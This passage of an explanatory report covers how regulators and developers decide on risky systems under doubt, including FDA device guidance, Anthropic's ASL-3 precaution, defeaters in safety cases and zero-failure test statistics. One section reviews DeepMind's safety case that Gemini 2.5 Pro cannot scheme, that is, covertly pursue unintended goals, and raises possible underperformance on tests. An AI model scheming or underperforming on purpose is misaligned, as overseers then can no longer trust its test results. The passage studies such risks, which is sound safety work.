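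The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A driverless taxi service might give its passengers a small gain and put pedestrians who never use it at slightly higher risk, and the total could still be positive. To prevent this, an approver can set a separate criterion for each exposed group, for example that pedestrians must be no worse off than they are now. The approver will then sometimes refuse a system that would have saved lives overall.

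Catastrophic losses cause a more basic problem. If L is a million and B is still 5, p must be below about 5 in a million. Tests can rarely show that p is that low, and the answer depends mostly on somebody's guess at the size of the loss. If the loss has no upper limit, the approver must refuse at any p above zero. If refusal also carries some small chance of an unlimited loss, both options are infinitely bad and the calculation can't choose between them. One way to avoid this is to set a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, much like the British limit for intolerable risk, and weigh benefits only for systems that fall below it. The calculation can't determine that ceiling, so someone still has to choose it.

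### How the US device regulator weighs doubt

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the riskiest medical devices may be sold. By law, their makers must show "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) contrasts this with absolute assurance and lists ten factors that help determine how much uncertainty is appropriate. The table shows whether each factor favors accepting more or less uncertainty.

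| Factor | Reason to accept more doubt |
|---|---|
| Probable benefits | They are large, or larger than those of existing options |
| Probable risks | They are small, or smaller than those of existing options |
| Evidence for existing options | It is weak too |
| Patients' views | Patients would accept the uncertainty |
| Public health need | The illness is serious and other options are poor |
| Feasibility of more evidence | The condition is too rare for a large trial |
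| Learning after approval | The maker can collect the missing data, and probably will |
| Mitigations | Labelling and similar measures are likely to work |
| Type of decision | The law sets a lower standard, as it does for some devices for very rare conditions |
| Earlier access | Patients would gain from having the device sooner |

Most of these factors fit into the threshold calculation. Large benefits and earlier access raise B, and good mitigations lower L. If a condition is rare, another trial costs more and takes longer, so it is less likely to be worth running. But the FDA doesn't weight the factors, so two careful reviewers could consider all ten and reach different decisions.

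The FDA also works through invented examples. In one, a device treats a condition that has resisted other treatments, and the agency has decided it must help at least 70% of patients. In the trial it helps 74%. The table shows how many patients the maker needs to support the 70% claim.

| Doubt the FDA accepts | One-sided significance level | Patients in the trial | Data required after approval |
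|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5% | 535 | None for this purpose |
| Modest | 5% | 385 | A modest study |
| High | 20% | 125 | Extensive collection, for example through a patient registry |

The significance level is the highest chance that a device with a true success rate of only 70% will pass the trial. At the 20% level, up to one such device in five would pass. The significance level differs from p in the threshold calculation, which also depends on how promising the device looked before the trial. The FDA warns against treating statistical measures as a complete account of the uncertainty, and expects to accept the highest level of doubt only rarely. The patient numbers are also optimistic, because a device with a true success rate of 74% would score below 74% in about half of trials.

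Another example is a diagnostic test that should detect 95% of cases. By conventional standards, the maker must test it on 120 people who have the condition, or on 80 if the FDA accepts more doubt.

A regulator who accepts a smaller trial is relying on data that have not been collected yet, and the FDA acknowledges that these can be hard to obtain. Once patients can get a device from their doctor, they have less reason to join a study of it. The agency therefore considers how likely the maker is to collect the data before relying on them. It can require the maker to collect them as a condition of approval, and withdraw the approval if the maker does not comply.

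Part of the FDA's reasoning fits machine learning badly. The agency says that devices generally need less clinical evidence than drugs, partly because people understand better how devices work and fail, but people rarely understand trained models that well. The guidance also doesn't cover 510(k), the route by which most AI-enabled devices reach the US market, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

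The guidance is not legally binding, but it is still current. The FDA listed it as final in August 2026, although it had withdrawn a different guidance, on the clinical evaluation of medical software, that January (McCarty 2026, *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*).

The FDA has not yet decided how much doubt to accept for generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. In August 2026 it released a discussion paper for comment. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one question was whether greater uncertainty before approval could be acceptable if the maker monitored the device closely afterwards. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not change policy. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving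 Target* that the agency has offered this trade-off before but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to follow through. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that a draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is too thin to support a value for p, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. The maker of a high-risk medical device has to show that it is safe, so the regulator refuses approval when evidence is missing. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and cars with missing evidence stay on the road because the regulator has to prove a defect before it can order a recall.

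The AI company Anthropic applied a version of the stricter rule in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, set capability thresholds and attached stronger safeguards to each. One threshold, as described in Anthropic's report on the decision, covered models able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making, obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to apply the safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

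Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, although it had not determined whether the model crossed that line. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests meant to stand in for weapons work. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop outsiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic called the step precautionary and said it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

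The doubt therefore led to approval with safeguards, which sacrificed much less than refusal would have. Anthropic reported moderate extra computing costs and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. The earlier figures show why developers should need strong evidence of safety to skip a precaution with small drawbacks. Suppose safeguards cause a loss of 0.5 whether or not the system is dangerous, and would reduce the loss from 100 to 20 if it is. They are worth having whenever p × 80 is more than 0.5, or p is above about 0.6%. Few developers could show that a dangerous capability was less likely than that, so "use the safeguards unless we can rule it out" is a sensible rule. If the only precaution were to withhold the system, p would have to be above 4.8% to justify it.

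The rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross another threshold, the one for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If no test can rule a capability out, the rule requires the safeguards for every new model, regardless of its test results.

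The policy that contained the 2025 rule is no longer in force. Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite, and had reached version 3.3 by late May. Under the new policy, the company publishes reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. The 2025 decision is still a good example of how such a rule works, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic would do today.

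Anthropic also had the burden of proving its own product safe and decided whether it had met that burden. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, partly addresses this by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### The case for waiting and the cost of waiting

The most common argument for waiting is that a regulator who refuses a system today can usually approve it later, but can't reverse the deaths that a bad approval causes. Waiting also allows time for the sort of test that was worth 2.54 in the example, but people die in the meantime too.

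In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled American road deaths under a policy that allows automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The model includes how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, and how the amount and safety of other driving change. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article from RAND, the research organisation where they worked, describes two of the scenarios.

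| | Early approval | Late approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer than human drivers | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the late scenario begins. They improve faster because more of them are on the road, gathering experience. Early approval saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves ran, and in the long term in all of them.

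That result depends on the assumption that early sales speed up improvement. If developers could learn as much from simulation and from small fleets with safety drivers, waiting would cause fewer additional deaths. The scenarios also compare policies over half a century, long enough that even a small early advantage can grow very large. Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

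A bigger difficulty for an approver in doubt is that the model assumes the cars' safety is known. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. The threshold calculation can account for the chance that a regulator who believes a car is 10% safer might be wrong. Suppose automated cars would drive 1% of American miles, on which human drivers would kill about 370 people a year. If the cars are 10% safer, approval saves 37 lives a year. If they are 20% more dangerous, it causes 74 more deaths a year. Approval is then justified as long as the probability that the cars are more dangerous is below 37/(37 + 74), or one in three. The regulator could approve with a great deal of doubt, because the harm from being wrong for a year is only twice the benefit of being right.

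Kalra herself raised the objection that changes this threshold most, which is that a crash could provoke a backlash that halts the whole industry. That might lead to more deaths in the long run than anything else in the model. If approving a bad car would cause the 74 deaths and also delay good cars long enough to cause another 1,000, the threshold drops from 33% to 3.3%. She thought the right policy probably lay somewhere between approving cars that are barely better than average and waiting for cars that are nearly perfect. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the backlash, so people who agree about how safe the cars are can still disagree about when to approve them.

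Early approval also shifts risk from one group to another. The people who die in the first years because the cars were not good enough are mostly not the people whom better cars will save in 2060, and many of them will be pedestrians or other drivers who never chose to take part. Defenders of early approval can reply that the people whom human drivers kill during a delay did not consent either. This reply is sound if the cars are safer from the start, but weaker if the regulator expects them to be more dangerous at first and to make up for it by saving lives later.

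The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made a similar case about medicine in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warning that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Unlike Kalra and Groves, the Chamber was arguing for the interests of its members, who include device makers and AI developers. Its general warning is also not evidence that any particular tool would help. To weigh the harm from delay, an approver needs an estimate of B for the tool in question.

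Waiting is also useful only if someone uses the time to learn more. A regulator who postpones a decision for two years without asking for new evidence will probably face the same p at the end, and patients or road users will have gone two years without a system that may well have been safe.

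## Finding and recording the doubts in a safety case

An approver who postpones a decision to get more evidence needs to know which evidence to ask for. The safety case is a poor guide by itself, because its writers chose the contents to support its claims. A more useful guide is a list of specific reasons the case might be wrong and what, if anything, people have done about each.

To list the doubts, someone asks how each claim, each piece of evidence and each step between them could be wrong, then investigates the answers. Some doubts turn out to be mistaken. Others lead to a change in the system or the argument that removes or reduces the doubt. They record any doubt that remains as one the approver has knowingly accepted.

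### What a defeater can attack

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute sort defeaters by the part of an argument they attack. One of their examples is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as his having renounced his citizenship. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as his having been born in London instead. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence. For example, if Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, being born there did not make him British. With either of the last two defeaters, Harry may still be British, but this argument no longer gives a reason to think so.

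How to respond to a defeater depends on its type. If a test may have been run on the wrong version of the software, which would undermine the evidence, someone can check the records. If the test left out night driving, which undercuts the step from the test to the claim, repeating the same test will not help.

### An example with a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car maker claims that its detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 on city streets. As evidence it offers a test on images of 50,000 pedestrians, of whom the detector missed one. At face value, the result supports the claim with 95% confidence, but only just, because the upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.95 in 10,000. (The example and its figures are imaginary.)

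The images may be mislabelled. The test can count a miss only if a human labeller marked the pedestrian, so someone in dark clothing whom both the labeller and the detector overlooked would not appear in the results. One such person would raise the upper limit to about 1.3 in 10,000, and the test would no longer support the claim. The maker therefore has a second team label every image without seeing the original labels. This team finds 30 unmarked pedestrians, all of whom the detector had found. This reduces the doubt, although a pedestrian whom both teams and the detector overlooked would still not be counted.

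The test may also be unrepresentative. All the images came from daytime drives, but the car is meant to work at night too. The maker collects night images of another 10,000 pedestrians, and the detector misses six of them, which confirms the doubt. The maker could retrain the detector, but instead asks for approval for daylight use only. That raises a new doubt about whether the car can detect when daylight has ended.

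Finally, the maker will update the software after approval and may fit a different camera, so the test results may no longer apply to the cars on the road. Nobody can resolve this doubt in advance, but the approver can accept it on condition that the maker repeats the tests before each change.

| Doubt | What it attacks | What the maker did | Status | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers overlooked pedestrians | The evidence | Had a second team relabel every image | Reduced; the approver accepted the rest | A crash involves someone the labellers might have overlooked |
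| The test had no night driving | The step from evidence to claim | Tested at night, then limited use to daylight | Confirmed, then dealt with | The maker applies for night use |
| The car may not recognize dusk | The claim about daylight use | Nothing yet | Open | Before approval |
| Updates may change the detector | The evidence | Agreed to repeat the tests | Accepted on that condition | Every update |

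The approver should not sign while the third row is open. The maker has limited the car to daylight because of a known weakness at night, and that limit works only if the car can recognize dusk.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers mostly document defeaters, or doubts about a safety case, in an ad hoc way. This makes the doubts hard to audit and leaves room to game the process. They propose a standard card that covers 16 points, including who found the doubt and how, how serious it is, the limits of any fix, the residual risk, and what should trigger a new review. They have tried the card on two systems but have not yet studied how well other people can use it.

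A tidy record can still leave serious doubts unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table that gives each defeater a target, a status and a weight. One is listed as "Acknowledged, unresolved" with a weight of "High". The paper warns against treating open defeaters as evidence that the safety case will fail. This warning is reasonable because an open doubt may be a false alarm, but an approver has no grounds to assume that it is.

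### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough and his colleagues based their approach on the philosopher Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim should grow as people eliminate reasons to doubt it. In one of their examples, a program consists of four blocks of code, and a test runs three of them successfully. The test eliminates three of the four reasons to suspect an obvious error. Running the same test again would eliminate no further reasons, so it should not raise confidence. They write the result as 3/4, but warn that this does not mean a 75% chance that the program is free of such errors.

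The approach developed into eliminative argumentation, in which writers put doubts beside the claims in the safety case diagram. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) extends it to evidence that does not exist yet. In one example, the doubt is that a small sorting program may contain a defect. Code inspection and tests resolve this doubt with moderate confidence. A mathematical proof would raise the confidence to high, but the diagram marks the proof as unavailable. An approver can therefore see what evidence is missing and how much confidence it would add, although the confidence levels are engineering judgements.

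BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used this kind of reasoning for its certification in 2018 and thought it made the safety case more honest. The company was judging its own work, as was the practitioner whose team found about 25 new problems by looking for defeaters.

### Separate confidence arguments

Many safety cases mix statements about how the system avoids harm with statements about how good the tests were, and readers can lose track of both. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes separating them. The safety argument covers only the hazards and how the system controls them. A second document, the confidence argument, gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument.

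Marked places in the diagram, called assurance claim points, link the two. These can be on a step of reasoning, a piece of evidence, or background information such as a list of hazards. At each point, the writers explain why people should believe that part of the safety argument, which gaps in knowledge remain, and why those gaps are tolerable.

Their example is an insulin pump. The safety argument relies on a document describing the pump's design, so the confidence argument has to address the possibility that a word processor corrupted the file. They answer that nobody has reported such a fault, and that tests of the finished pump would expose a wrong description. They also consider patients who alter their pumps, and again cite a lack of reports, along with automatic checks that would probably detect tampering. The tests and checks are the better reasons, because a lack of reports is weak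 evidence unless somebody would have noticed the problem and reported it.

When a gap matters, Hawkins and colleagues suggest changing the design, restricting how people use the system, adding an independent line of argument, or gathering more evidence. The car maker in the example chose the second remedy when it limited the car to daylight. Hawkins and colleagues would tolerate a gap if the effort of closing it would be out of proportion to the risk. To judge this, they ask how likely the missing evidence is to be unfavourable, and how much of the safety argument would fail if it were.

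For a large system, explaining every step this way may be impractical, so they would start with the parts of the argument that account for the greatest reduction in risk. They report that separation made arguments clearer, but they base this only on their own preliminary experience.

### The stages of AMLAS

These methods help people record doubts but do little to help them think of any. For machine learning, a group at the University of York has produced AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that guides developers through the places where doubts are likely to arise. The original version is Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and the journal version is Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The table lists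 the six stages and adds an example of a doubt about a pedestrian detector at each.

| Stage | Evidence it produces | A doubt to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A description of the system, its surroundings, its hazards and the model's role | The hazard list leaves out sudden braking for no reason |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the model, checked against the system and its operating domain | The requirements ignore wheelchair users |
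| 3. Data | Data requirements, quality checks, and separate sets of data for development, internal testing and verification | Labellers overlooked pedestrians |
| 4. Model learning | The trained model and its results on the internal test data | A good average score hides rare but dangerous misses |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that had no influence on training, or mathematical proofs | The verification images came from the same few streets as the training images |
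| 6. Deployment | Tests of the model inside the complete system | The car's camera differs from the one that took the images |

Each stage ends with its own argument, and together these arguments form the safety case for the model. Developers often have to return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that a road-sign detector fails in certain conditions, they may need to rewrite the requirements (stage 2) and collect more data (stage 3) before retraining it.

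*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* describes what its writers believe was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not created it. Their pedestrian detector worked only in a simulator and in a very limited operating domain. They found simulated images especially limiting as examples of scenes without pedestrians. The formula for choosing between candidate models also contained important trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. An approver should ask to see that formula, because it may determine how many false alarms count as much as one missed pedestrian.

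AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train on labelled examples before use. Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with generative AI such as large language models, so a chatbot developer cannot simply follow the six stages.

### A second argument for the same claim

Another way to deal with doubt is to support a claim with two separate arguments, so that one may still support it if the other fails. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects this for software in safety-critical parts of nuclear installations, and calls the two arguments "legs". For the "production excellence" leg, the developer shows that it followed good standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. For the "independent confidence-building" leg, a separate team examines the finished software, how the developer made it, and the testing.

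ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise the regulator, found that the guidance does not make clear what each leg is meant to prove. It could mean that each leg shows separately that the software is fit for its purpose. It could also mean that the production leg shows this, and the independent team then concentrates on its weak spots. A third possibility is that the production leg shows only that the developer worked well, and the independent leg has to establish fitness. In that case, an approver who believed there were two arguments for fitness would have only one.

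Even two full arguments can share a mistake. Suppose each leg would wrongly pass an unsafe system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will pass it only 1% of the time. But suppose 5% of unsafe systems have a flaw in a requirement that both teams take for granted, so neither can find it. If each leg still wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems overall, and their other errors are independent, both legs will pass about 5%. For example, two teams assessing a pedestrian detector might both wrongly pass it because they follow the same labelling guide, which leaves out people in wheelchairs.

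A second argument can lower confidence. Goodenough and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Littlewood and Wright in which two arguments together may not justify more confidence than one, and could in theory justify less. This might happen if the independent team's tests show that the developer misunderstood a requirement, which would also cast doubt on the developer's own tests. The approver would still be better off, because the earlier confidence was misplaced.

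A second team that doesn't know the developer's results is less likely to repeat the developer's thinking, but it cannot aim its work at known weaknesses. The report for ONR suggests that choosing the independent checks after seeing the developer's results may sometimes be better. It also describes further difficulties with machine learning, such as how a second team should check a specification that exists only in the training data.

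### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is in) and the ability to act covertly as well as the most skilled people can. It used tests of each ability to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

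*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers from outside DeepMind examined that safety case. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They read DeepMind's paper separately before discussing it, listed defeaters for every part of the argument, and worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion.

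The paper lacked much of what the reviewers needed. It did not define "severe harm", or make clear whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools and memory it might use. It applied to "internal deployment" but did not give full details of which employees would use the model and for what. The argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve, but the paper did not give conditions under which the argument would stop being valid. The reviewers also had no access to any hazard analysis behind the argument.

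The reviewers then questioned the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind had used to argue that a model would need exceptional covert ability to do so. One of their main examples was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, without anyone acting covertly. An accident differs from deliberate harm, but the premise was general enough that one clear exception counts against it. The reviewers' other main example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it deployed faulty code, less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

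The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the tests of covert ability were partly dependent on each other, so they gave less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. DeepMind had also not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

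DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters, which it called important, but it expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, though it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that nobody could accept the risks on that basis. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly treats a safety case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

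In the earlier example, the approver could tolerate a probability of up to 4.8% that the system was unsafe. Open doubts might add anywhere from 1 to 20 percentage points to the probability that it is unsafe. Without at least a rough estimate of how much they add, the approver cannot tell whether the risk is below that threshold, even if each doubt has been marked "accepted".

The review has limits too. The reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make such a decision or meant it only as research. They had little contact with the company, so some of the gaps may be in what it published rather than in what it knew. They also tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to guard against a bias towards finding it safe. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they praised DeepMind for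 presenting its argument more openly than most developers.

The reviewers noted that, with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing documents instead of spending months filling the gaps themselves. Other approvers can also save time by checking the definitions and scope before they examine any test results.

### How the search for doubts goes wrong

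A useful defeater gives a particular reason to doubt a claim, which someone can then check. If the claim is that the labels are correct, a useful defeater might be that labellers often overlook people who are partly hidden by parked cars. A common mistake is to write a defeater that merely reverses the claim, such as "the labels are not correct". Rebutting it only restates the original claim, as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*.

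People who did not write the safety case may raise better doubts about it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote model arguments for autonomous systems with machine learning and held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters. Published examples of defeaters are hard to find. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 that often found partial safety cases with no mention of defeaters. Even including the researchers' own work, the search produced only six safety arguments.

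Reviewers can also check the notation and neglect the reasoning. Assurance 2.0, the method that the DeepMind reviewers used, has software that checks whether the claims in a diagram fit together. The software treats each step of reasoning as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, so a safety case that nobody has read can look the same as one that has survived a careful review. A doubt also stops counting against the top claim once someone marks it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and colleagues require a justification for that mark, but only a person can judge whether it is a good one.

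A safety case can contain errors in notation without errors in reasoning, or the reverse. The DeepMind reviewers listed an "either/or" argument among the breaches of their notation's rules. But the form of the argument was valid, because if a model needs two abilities to cause harm, showing that it lacks either one is enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found a safety case for frontier AI that linked the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks directly to evidence, without explaining why the evidence was sufficient. They warn that such work could turn into "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision. Hawkins likewise expects more from a better process than from new notation.

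The hardest problem is knowing when to stop looking for doubts. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts replaces the question of whether the evidence is sufficient with the question of whether the list is complete. Developers can answer by describing who searched and how, but that answer can be doubted too. Hawkins and colleagues also observed the opposite problem, where writers keep adding anything that might be relevant to safety until readers can no longer find the important parts.

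As with tests, the approver can stop investigating a doubt on the list when no likely answer would change the decision. That rule cannot cover doubts nobody has thought of. One partial check is to give the safety case to a new reviewer who has not seen the list. If the reviewer quickly finds several serious doubts missing from the list, the search stopped too early. If they find none, the approver can be a little more confident, though less so if the reviewer shares everyone else's training and assumptions.

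## Working out what test results can support

Some doubts about a safety case are about whether a test was large enough. Under certain conditions, probability theory gives an exact answer. The simplest example is a test with no failures.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability that a system fails on one trial, such as one image or one mile. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances on the next, the probability of getting through n trials without a failure is:

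(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. If p were higher than about 3/n, the system would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. So after n trials without a failure, we can have 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

If a detector finds the pedestrian in each of 3,000 images, the rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 images without a miss. With a single miss, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, which is why the imaginary car maker with one miss in 50,000 only just supported its claim. For 99% confidence and no failures, the number is 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based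 Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that must respond correctly 4,602 times in a row to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

In medicine this is called the "rule of three", which first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Drug companies use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when nobody in a trial had it. If none of 300 patients had a stroke, the drug could still cause strokes in up to 1 in 100 patients.

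The 95% is the chance that a bad detector, one that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, would fail the test. It is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose half of the detectors that makers submit are bad and the other half miss almost no pedestrians. About 5% of those that pass the 3,000-image test will be bad. If nine in ten of the submitted detectors were bad, 31% of those that pass would be. The approval threshold applies to the probability that a detector that passed is bad, which nobody can calculate from the test alone.

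### Fatality-free miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million, the number of miles driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

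A fleet of 3,000 cars could gather the evidence in five months. But running 3,000 driverless cars on public roads is already large-scale deployment, so the evidence would arrive too late to inform the first decision to approve them.

A car that is safer than human drivers could also fail this test. A car with half their death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even one with a tenth of their death rate has a 26% chance of failing. Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car's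 injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The death rate would still be uncertain, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and handle a few deadly situations badly.

### Conditions the rule needs

The rule holds only if the trials are representative of real use, which is hard to ensure for a city street. Failure rates also vary with the conditions, and *CUBICS* (2026) argues for estimating them separately for each situation. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 images show night scenes and the rest show daytime scenes. The full set supports a limit of 1 miss in 1,000, but the night images alone support a limit of 3 in 100.

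The trials must also be independent, but machine-learning data often come in clusters. If the 3,000 images are frames from 100 short videos, and the detector tends to find or miss the same person throughout a video, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 3,000. The limit is then about 3 in 100 again. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an extreme case in which every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability just over 1 in 10,000 would then have almost a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, and a million passes would be no stronger evidence than one.

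The system must stay the same throughout the test. Developers of driverless cars frequently retrain their models and change their software, and no company would leave its cars unchanged for 12.5 years to finish a test. Strictly, the count restarts with each update, although researchers have methods for reusing some evidence from earlier versions or other places.

Test results include only the failures that someone noticed. When a study reports that a treatment had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The Dublin figures, for example, could not include clots that both the tool and the radiologists missed.

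### Conservative Bayesian inference

An approver usually knows more about a system than its test results. For example, the developer may have proved part of the software correct or tested it in simulation. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then raises the probability of the rates under which the results were likely.

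A full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone knows that much. Assessors often fill the gaps with a convenient mathematical curve. Salako and Zhao compare three such curves with the same average failure probability, 1 in 10,000. The chance that the true failure probability is no higher than this average is 60%, 63% or 83%, depending on the curve. When a test has few failures or none, the choice of curve can decide the outcome of the assessment.

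In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many different priors fit that statement. The assessor finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test and reports that figure. Anyone who accepts the stated belief and the assumptions about the tests should be at least that confident.

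*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the 275-million-mile problem. Before any road testing, an imaginary assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

1. Place the favourable 90% as pessimistically as possible. The car is then exactly 100 times as safe, and no better.
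2. Place the other 10% where the test is least likely to expose it. The car is then just slightly more dangerous than human drivers. A much more dangerous car would probably have caused a death during the test.
3. Work out how likely each car is to complete the test. Over 69 million miles without a death, the chance is about 99.2% for the first and 47% for the second.
4. Multiply by the prior probabilities. This gives 0.9 × 99.2% = 89.3% and 0.1 × 47% = 4.7%. The first is 95% of the total.

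So 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of the earlier figure. The table shows how much the required mileage depends on the prior. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times as safe | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

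The last row follows from the assessor's initial confidence. Someone who is already 95% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers must be at least 95% confident that it is at least as safe as them. A sceptical assessor, by contrast, needs many more miles than Kalra and Paddock's rule suggests.

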